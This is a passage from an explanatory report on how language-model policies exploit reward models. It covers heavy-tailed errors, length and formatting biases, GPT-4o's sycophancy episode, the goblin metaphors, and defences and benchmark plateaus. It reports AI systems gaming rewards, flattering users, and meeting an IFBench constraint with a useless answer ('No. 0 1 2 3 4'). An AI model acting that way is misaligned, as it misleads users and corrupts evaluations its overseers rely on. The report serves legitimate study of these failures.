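With a higher threshold, the same gain takes even less KL divergence. Producing responses that score above a million once in 100,000 times also adds about 15 points, at a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would need a KL divergence of at least 112.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. When the heavy tail comes from errors, the true quality of such a policy is no better than the starting model's, because nearly all its responses are unchanged. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without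 limit. Their proof establishes that bad policies with high scores exist, but they acknowledge that training might not find them.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that penalties based on Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence can close this loophole for a broad class of heavy tails. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself before taking the logarithm, so a rare response that becomes ten million times as likely raises it much more. For the policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, the Rényi divergence is about 11.5, while the KL divergence is 0.16. The paper's experiments supported the theory, but the researchers created the heavy tails themselves.

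Best-of-N is less exposed to rare errors because it can make a response at most N times as likely. With 1,000 samples, a one-in-a-billion response still appears at most one time in a million. But with enough samples, heavy tails matter for best-of-N too. Gui and colleagues worked out what happens in the long run when quality has an upper limit.

| Kind of error | Quality of the winner as N grows |
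|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Levels off above the starting average |
| Student's t (heavy tails) | Eventually returns to the starting average |
| Normal, but largest for poor responses | Can end below the starting average |

Heavy-tailed errors alone bring quality back to the starting model's level. For quality to fall below that level, errors have to be related to quality, so that the responses with the most inflated scores are also worse than average. This can happen even when errors are normally distributed. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of such errors, the reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet the winner's quality eventually declined.

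Quality can also return to average too slowly to notice. With the heaviest tails simulated, quality peaked and fell within 512 samples. With a much lighter-tailed Student's t distribution, it was still rising at 512, although the theory predicts an eventual decline.

### Do real reward models have such tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. When Starling scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot, the scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. Its scores for random token strings were more ambiguous, but a chatbot is a more realistic starting policy.

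Random samples seldom contain extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with an optimisation method from jailbreak research. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own text, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search therefore didn't find the exploit described in the theorem, a large gain in score at low KL divergence. However, it covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and results from two 2023 models may not apply to current ones.

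If errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues found needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality. A policy that selects for high errors may produce features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Gui and colleagues' tests on real responses support the first explanation. They used 13 reward models to score responses that Frick and colleagues had collected for five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. They then compared how often the four highest-scoring responses were correct with the average for all 32. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top four were at least as likely to be correct as the average. The six exceptions all involved writing Python programs.

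In three of those six, picking the highest-scoring program was worse than picking one at random. With 32 samples, the share of correct programs was lower than with random choice by 16.5 percentage points for Starling-7B, 17.1 points for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 points for Nemotron-340B, the largest reward model in the set. Starling-7B appears to be the model whose scores Kwa and colleagues found to be light-tailed. If so, a reward model with no sign of extreme scores can still systematically give bad responses the highest scores.

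With a fourth reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two samples and then fell by 5.9 points, a pattern of over-optimisation. Such failures were rare overall. In a separate test with 256 answers to each maths problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically reliable decline when given both the question and the answer.

These results also qualify the idea that only the highest-scoring responses matter. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting the number of samples would help. The accuracy was 0.983 with a measure based on the highest-scoring responses, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.972 with ordinary ranking accuracy, a difference within the margin of error. In this sample, the reward models that failed on the highest-scoring responses were mostly poor at ranking overall too, though in principle a model can rank well overall and still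 fail at the top.

Both measures require knowing which responses are correct. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tries to do without that knowledge by using the distribution of scores for each prompt to decide how cautious the selection rule should be. Its "heavy tail" means that many responses score close to a fixed maximum, unlike the rare, enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues describe. It reports better results than plain best-of-N on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Gui and colleagues did not test this method, but in their data a simpler measure of how widely the top scores are spread did worse than guessing, at 0.355. Two reward models can produce identical distributions of scores even if one gives its highest scores to working programs and the other to broken ones.

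## What have models learned to exploit, and what has reduced it?

Researchers look for exploits in the text of responses, because the distribution of scores doesn't show which responses score highest. They compare a policy's responses before and after training, or change one feature of a response and measure how the score changes. The best-documented exploits are length, formatting and agreement with the user. An exploit can begin in the preference data, in a reward model that amplifies a slight tendency in the data, or in policy training that amplifies a slight tendency in the reward model. A defence aimed at one of these stages may do little about exploits that begin at another.

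### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on three datasets: general questions with human labels, technical questions with labels based on upvotes, and conversations in which a language model had written one helpful and one deliberately unhelpful reply. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

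To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, the study sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total on general questions, 27% in conversations and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from writing longer responses. The technical answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had little room to grow.

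The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. They set L between 120 and 250, depending on the dataset. The table shows how often simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, preferred the resulting responses to the starting policy's.

| Source of the responses | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
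|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The annotators may have favoured length, but that can't explain the whole result, because on general questions and conversations the longest of eight samples was longer on average than the responses from the policy trained with the formula, yet it won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Some of the extra length was probably useful, but the reward models added almost nothing beyond what a formula for length could provide.

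All three datasets favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores were strongly correlated with length, at 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversations. Singhal and colleagues therefore attributed the correlations mainly to the reward models, which had exaggerated a small imbalance in the data. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation for both kinds of question but left it at 0.62 for conversations. It also cut accuracy on general questions from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, which shows that the reward model had learned very little without length to go on. Augmenting the data worked better, reducing the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy.

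Newer data contain the same imbalance. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that the responses people preferred in public chatbot comparisons were on average 20% longer than the ones they rejected. In a different set of comparisons judged by GPT-4, the difference was 36%. But training doesn't always make a policy wordier. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a small policy's responses became 3% shorter after training with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The starting policy may already have been so wordy that longer responses wouldn't have earned a higher reward.

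### Lists, bold text and emojis

Good answers may use more formatting because better language models write them. To separate the effect of formatting from that of quality, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took responses that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and removed only that pattern. They made 200 pairs for each pattern and counted how often a judge or reward model preferred the formatted version.

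| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX (Bradley-Terry) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias (Bradley-Terry) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities separately) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

The researchers treat 50% as unbiased, which is debatable, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. The percentages measure how often the formatted response wins, not by how much. If two responses are otherwise identical and bold text adds even a hundredth of a point, the bold response wins every time. A preference that small could still matter in a GRPO group of nearly equal responses.

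FsfairX's preferences match its training data, in which preferred responses contained bold text, lists and links more often than rejected ones, and emojis less often. The difference for bold text was small (2.4% of preferred responses and 1.7% of rejected ones), but the reward model almost always prefers bold text. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

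A controlled experiment confirmed that preference data can cause the bias toward lists and bold text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every response with either format from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had the format. Before they added these pairs, the reward model scored the response with a list higher 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

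These few pairs probably have such a large effect because no other pair in the dataset penalizes formatting. The two responses in each pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding formatting. Real datasets contain some pairs in which the formatted response lost, which should weaken the effect.

Training amplified the bias further. The researchers used four of these reward models to label a Llama 3 chatbot's own responses, then trained the chatbot on the labeled responses with DPO. All four resulting policies used more bold text and lists than the original, including the one whose reward model was trained on preference data that contained neither. That reward model may have favored formatting because of the language model it was built on, or the chatbot's better answers may have been the formatted ones.

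Formatting bias increased more when the reward model kept scoring fresh responses during training. A policy trained with DPO in several rounds was about as biased after 20,000 prompts as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single round, and it became more biased as training continued. PPO also produced more formatting than single-round DPO. As the policy produces more formatted responses, the reward model has more of them to reward in the next round.

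### Agreement with the user

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

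OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and the chatbot's memory of past conversations may also have contributed to sycophancy in some cases.

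A useful signal could have this effect if it is given enough weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, training favours the flattering answer once feedback has more than a third of the weight. Several changes that each shift the balance slightly could together pass that threshold, which fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

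OpenAI's account doesn't show that a Bradley-Terry model was at fault. A thumbs-up rates a single response, while a Bradley-Terry model learns from comparisons between pairs of responses, and OpenAI did not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward or what produced the primary reward signal. It also published no measurements that separate the effect of the new signal from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

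Testing also failed to stop the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. If users' approval is part of the reward, a test that measures their approval will tend to miss the exploit.

Sycophancy has not disappeared since. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't show what caused it.

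### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

OpenAI traced another exploit much further. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them.

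OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the model uses for every response, so a habit learned in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins.

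This is stronger evidence about the cause than the sycophancy account, because OpenAI examined the reward directly. But OpenAI did not say what kind of reward model was involved or why the reward favoured creatures. To fix the problem, it retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

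### Stronger KL penalties

The KL penalty is the standard way to keep a policy from drifting too far, but it penalises helpful and harmful changes alike. When Singhal and colleagues tripled its strength, from 0.04 to 0.12, responses to general questions shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but technical answers only went from 257 to 250, and conversational replies grew from 94 to 97. The simulated annotators preferred the responses from ordinary PPO in 55 to 57% of comparisons on all three datasets.

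The stronger penalty also didn't reliably shift the policy's reward gains away from length. The share of the gain unrelated to length rose from 2% to 15% on general questions but fell from 27% to 19% in conversations. This broadly agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty has an effect like stopping training early.

Still, removing the KL penalty altogether lowered the length-only policies' win rate in conversations from 64% to 51%. The penalty seems to block exploits that require strange text, such as endless repetition. It is much weaker against longer answers, bullet points or compliments, because the starting policy already produces these fairly often and making them more common adds little KL divergence.

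### Reshaping the reward

Reward shaping changes the score before the policy learns from it. Singhal and colleagues subtracted a running average from the scores and divided by a running standard deviation. This shortened responses on all three datasets, to 128, 249 and 82 tokens, although they remained longer than the starting policy's. Quality was about the same as with ordinary PPO on the dataset of general questions but lower on the other two datasets. When they penalized length directly, training failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets, which suggests that the policies had few ways to raise it other than writing longer responses.

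Another approach is to limit how much a very high score can add to the reward. For example, the reward could be σ(r − r₀), where r is the response's score and r₀ is the score of a reference response. Raising r from r₀ to r₀ + 2 then adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from r₀ + 4 to r₀ + 6 adds only 0.016. A policy therefore gains little from pushing scores to extremes, where they are least reliable.

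But this transformation never changes which response scores higher. If the reward model scores a padded answer above a concise one, the reshaped reward does too, and best-of-N picks the same response as before. GRPO can also undo much of the effect. Three responses that score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 before reshaping and −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00 afterwards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches the compressed rewards again. Reward clustering avoids this when it gives all the responses the same reward.

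### Why an ensemble can agree on the wrong answer

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that this helps reduce overoptimization. Ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, according to the title of a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues from the same year, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

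The benefit depends on whether the reward models make different mistakes. Write each model's score as

score = true quality + shared error + individual error.

Averaging k models divides the variance of the individual error by k but leaves the shared error unchanged. Suppose, as in the earlier example of overrated winners, that one model's total error has the same variance as true quality and that everything is normally distributed. The table shows how much of the winning response's above-average score reflects true quality.

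| Reward models averaged | All error is individual | Half the error variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 63% |
| 20 | 95% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

With half the error variance shared, five models achieve most of the possible improvement, and adding more hardly helps.

More cautious ways of combining scores also fail to remove biases that the reward models share. An ensemble can use the lowest score instead of the average, or subtract a penalty when its models disagree. Both methods protect against a response that one model overrates and the others don't. But if five reward models each add about 2 points for a list, the lowest score still includes those points, and the bonus adds no disagreement to penalise. Reward models are likely to share such biases if they are trained on the same preference pairs or built on the same language model.

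Training also favours responses that exploit errors shared by every reward model in the ensemble. Averaging the models' scores removes most of the reward gained from an error that only one model makes, but it doesn't reduce the reward from an error they all make.

### Separating quality from formatting

If developers know what a policy exploits, they can remove it from the score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues adapted ODIN, a method others had developed for length, to formatting. The reward model produces two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum. A second loss pushes the quality score's correlation with the amount of formatting towards zero and raises the formatting score's correlation with it. Developers then train the policy on the quality score alone.

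Bold text appears in few responses, so many training batches contain none, and the correlation becomes unstable. The researchers grouped together pairs with formatting and skipped the second loss for batches without formatting.

| Training method | Chooses bold | Chooses lists | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5 |
| Delete all pairs with bold text or lists | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4 |
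| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7 |

Deletion removed the bias too, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. (The averages exclude test pairs in which only one response had bold text or a list.) The two-score method removed the bias without reducing accuracy, but it works only for exploits that developers know about and can count. Nobody would have thought to count mentions of goblins, and a flattering tone is harder to measure than the number of asterisks.

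### Keeping the scores under control

Hong and colleagues tried to make reward models more robust without naming any particular exploit. They noticed that the final layer's weights barely change in size during training, so the network widens reward gaps mainly by moving hidden states apart. The sizes of the hidden states become more and more uneven, and they vary unpredictably on new kinds of text. The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

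penalty = λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)².

Hong and colleagues describe this as a restraint on extreme scores, but the formula doesn't limit the reward gap directly. If a pair's scores move apart by equal amounts, their sum stays the same and so does the penalty. Write m for the midpoint between a pair's two scores. Over random batches of B pairs, the penalty averages

λ × (mean of m)² + λ × (variance of m) / B.

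It therefore discourages midpoints from differing widely between prompts, whereas the ordinary loss leaves them unconstrained. It is not obvious from the formula why this should help with ranking, but the researchers found that hidden states became more even in size.

They tested the method with ArmoRM as the gold reward. The gold reward stopped improving about halfway through training when the policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, but it kept rising when the penalty was used. In a test with a larger reward model and no gold reward, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 47.8% to 55.7%. In these comparisons, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy on the easy comparisons fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The reward model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers.

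The main benefit of a milder version of the penalty was shorter responses of similar quality. The policy trained with it wrote responses 39% shorter than the one trained with the ordinary reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length, was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy.

*reWordBench* (2025) addresses irrelevant differences more directly by training a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. This training also made the model more robust to changes quite unlike paraphrasing, except on safety questions, which the training data did not cover. A language model judge preferred outputs chosen with this reward model to those chosen with an ordinary one.

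### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used a reward model to find its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy that has learned to write good responses. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most likely next tokens that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. This should produce a good response that the reward model scores too low. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

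REFORM keeps a new response only if the reward model misranks it against the original response it is paired with. It then adds the pair to the training data with the correct label and retrains the reward model. The researchers searched for variants of only 5% of the original pairs, choosing those with the lowest loss because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence training. On one safety dataset, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790.

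They then tested the reward models on responses with added padding, repeated phrases, or harmful words that were misspelled or written in capitals. The retrained models usually lost less accuracy than the originals, except on capitals in some tests. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, drops this small could be chance. After PPO, Gemini also rated responses from the policy trained with the new reward model as less harmful.

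The method's main advantage is that nobody has to guess the exploit in advance, but it assumes each new response is good or bad based on which policy wrote it, which is its main risk. One supposedly good response refused to help with a cyberattack but was full of random capitals and misspellings. The reward model scored it below a harmful answer, which is a mistake, but a trained policy would rarely write such text. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the new responses. They also acknowledge that the search finds failures without explaining them and cannot cover every way of rewording a response.

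## Why do gains on complex instruction following level off?

Reward hacking makes a policy's responses worse in ways its reward model doesn't detect. A plateau is a different problem, in which the responses stop improving. People use "plateau" for three situations with different causes.

| Proxy reward during training | Benchmark score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops rising | Stops rising | The reward model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, or the policy rarely produces anything better |
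| Keeps rising | Stops rising or falls | The policy earns reward for things that the benchmark doesn't measure |
| Rising or flat | Close to its maximum | The benchmark has few failures left to fix |

Errors in a reward model can't explain why a score levels off at its maximum, so it helps to check current scores before looking at training.

### The benchmarks and their current scores

IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check, such as mentioning a certain word at least three times. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to these constraints, since some with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. They built IFBench, which attaches 58 new kinds of constraint to 300 prompts from real users, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models such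 as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

FollowBench and InFoBench include requirements that a program can't check, so a language model marks the responses. FollowBench adds constraints to a prompt one at a time, up to five. They concern content, situation, style, format or examples, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). For example, a prompt might ask how economic data could affect US interest rates, with a content constraint that the answer must also consider inflation. InFoBench splits each of its 500 prompts into separate requirements and reports the share of them that a model meets.

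*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding of the five. It contains 1,645 dialogues written by human experts. Some are single prompts with at least six instructions. In others, an instruction from an earlier turn still applies, or a system prompt sets rules for the whole conversation. The experts kept only dialogues on which a model had failed. They also wrote the grading criteria, which average between 6 and 10 per dialogue depending on the category. A response passes only if it meets all of them.

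| Benchmark | Marked by | A leading result |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Program | 95.0% (Qwen3.5-27B, June 2026) |
| IFBench | Program | 83.3% (Grok 4.3, November 2026) |
| AdvancedIF | Language model | 77.9% (GPT-5, late 2025) |
| InFoBench | Language model | 87.3% (GPT-4) |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | Language model | 83.7% (GPT-4) |

The IFEval score comes from the leaderboard site LLM Stats, and the IFBench score comes from Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page. The scores for the other three benchmarks are from older models, and current models would probably do better.

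IFEval is clearly near its ceiling, but it is less clear whether IFBench is. In May 2026, the research institute Ai2 (2026), which made IFBench, wrote that the benchmark had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from an overall index of model ability "due to saturation". The top IFBench score rose only from 82.9% in May to 83.3% in November. But if IFBench were at its ceiling, the best models would all have similar scores, and in May the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them was near the top of the overall index.

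One explanation, which has little to do with reward models, is that developers focus on other skills. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that they concentrate on coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. How much a model reasons before answering can also matter. Yun He and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average on AdvancedIF fell from 68.4% to 60.9% when it did only minimal thinking, although Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

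Some of the points that models miss on IFBench may not be worth gaining. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required the answer to contain exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which earns full marks on IFBench. Language model judges gave this response 2.00 out of 10 for quality, and gave 9.33 to its answer to the same question without the constraint. Among the frontier models tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. A model could therefore score lower on IFBench partly because it prioritizes answering the question over meeting the constraint.

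### How all-or-nothing marking affects the curve

If a model meets each of eight independent criteria 95% of the time, it meets all eight only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the time.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all eight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Improving from 50% to 70% on each criterion adds only about 5 points to the pass rate, while improving from 95% to 99% adds 26. All-or-nothing marking can therefore make a weak model's progress look like a plateau. A strong model's score looks low, but small improvements raise it a lot, so the marking doesn't explain a plateau near the top.

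The table exaggerates how much having many criteria lowers the pass rate, because real failures aren't independent. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, met 70.1% of the individual criteria in the single-prompt part of AdvancedIF. With an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, independent failures would give a pass rate of about 7%, but the model passed 30.9%. Its failures must be concentrated in certain prompts.

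The number of criteria doesn't explain all the differences within AdvancedIF either. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single prompts but 73.9% of the conversations with earlier instructions, although the conversations had fewer criteria on average (6.1). Following an instruction from several turns ago seems to be harder in itself.

### Why one preference teaches little about one constraint

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from overall preferences, but a response can fail a benchmark prompt by breaking a single constraint. Suppose a prompt has eight criteria, including a word limit, and each of two responses has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one. A perfectly careful judge prefers the response that meets more criteria and tosses a coin if they tie.

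When only one response respects the word limit, it wins about 74% of the time. In the other 26% of cases, the response that broke the limit wins because it did better on other criteria or won the coin toss. The labels in those cases are wrong about the word limit, even though the judge never miscounted. A program that checked the limit directly would label every case correctly.

With enough pairs, a network can still learn that respecting the limit helps, because the other criteria average out. But constraints depend on the prompt. An emoji at the end of every sentence is right when the user asks for it and usually wrong otherwise, so rewarding emojis in general doesn't help. The network has to identify the constraint in the prompt, then check the whole response against it. A preference for longer or more polished answers is easier to learn because it applies to nearly every prompt. Real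 judges also weigh accuracy and style, which further weakens the evidence about each constraint.

### How well reward models detect a broken constraint

The Precise Instruction Following section of RewardBench 2 tests this skill directly. Malik and colleagues added a constraint of the kind used in IFBench to each of 160 prompts. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The right response follows the constraint, while the three wrong ones give much the same explanation but leave emojis out. A program determined which responses followed the constraint, and the researchers checked by hand that following it had not made the right response worse in other ways.

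| Reward model or judge | Picks the right response out of four |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry models that Malik and colleagues trained from Tulu 3 8B | 33–39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9% |
| Skywork V1 8B (Bradley-Terry) | 42.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Skywork V2 8B (Bradley-Terry) | 66.3% |

With only 160 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points. Skywork V2's lead over Gemini could be due to chance, but its lead over Skywork V1 is too large for that.

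The Bradley-Terry formula can't be the whole problem, because general language models used as judges don't use it and also struggle. Claude Opus 4 did no better than Skywork V1, a far smaller model. As on RM-Bench, Skywork V2 did much better than V1 with the same loss and better data. These judges and reward models both have trouble checking an exact requirement by reading, though a program can check it easily.

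A reward model that picks the right response 40% of the time still provides some training signal for meeting constraints. But if meeting them affects the score less than length or style does, training mostly changes length and style. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the share of constraints the policy meets hardly moves.

### Why nearly equal scores make learning slow

A reward model can also cause a plateau even if it ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how much the scores of a policy's responses to the same prompt differ. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance.

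Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of four responses. Reward model A ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores, perhaps because it uses most of its range for responses that this policy never writes. Reward model B puts three of the six pairs in the wrong order but spreads the scores widely.

| Response | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 |
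| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.03 | 3 |

Reinforcement learning raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score is above the average. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each response, the initial rate of improvement is therefore proportional to

average of (score − mean score) × (quality − mean quality),

which is the covariance of score and quality. It is 0.0125 for A and 0.25 for B, so true quality at first rises 20 times as fast with the less accurate reward model.

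Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is an average over the training prompts. This minimum applies to both proxy and gold reward. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. Low variance makes the slope of the training objective small, and the proof also shows that the slope can't quickly become steep again. For the simplest kind of policy, they proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast, provided that the inaccurate one gives a good response a much higher score than all the others.

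### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained five Bradley-Terry reward models on different mixtures of on-policy responses (written by the policy itself) and off-policy responses (written by other models). They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale to keep the comparison fair.

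| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, half on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, no on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain, at 0.94, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers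 designed to be accurate and slow.

The advantage of high variance faded with longer training. Gains in gold reward levelled off sooner when policies were trained on the proxies than when they were trained on the gold reward itself, and the gains from proxy training sometimes reversed. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy. That model was inaccurate, so the gain didn't carry over to the gold reward. Low variance can therefore explain why a policy learns too slowly to improve within its training budget, but high variance doesn't guarantee a better policy.

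### How GRPO changes the argument

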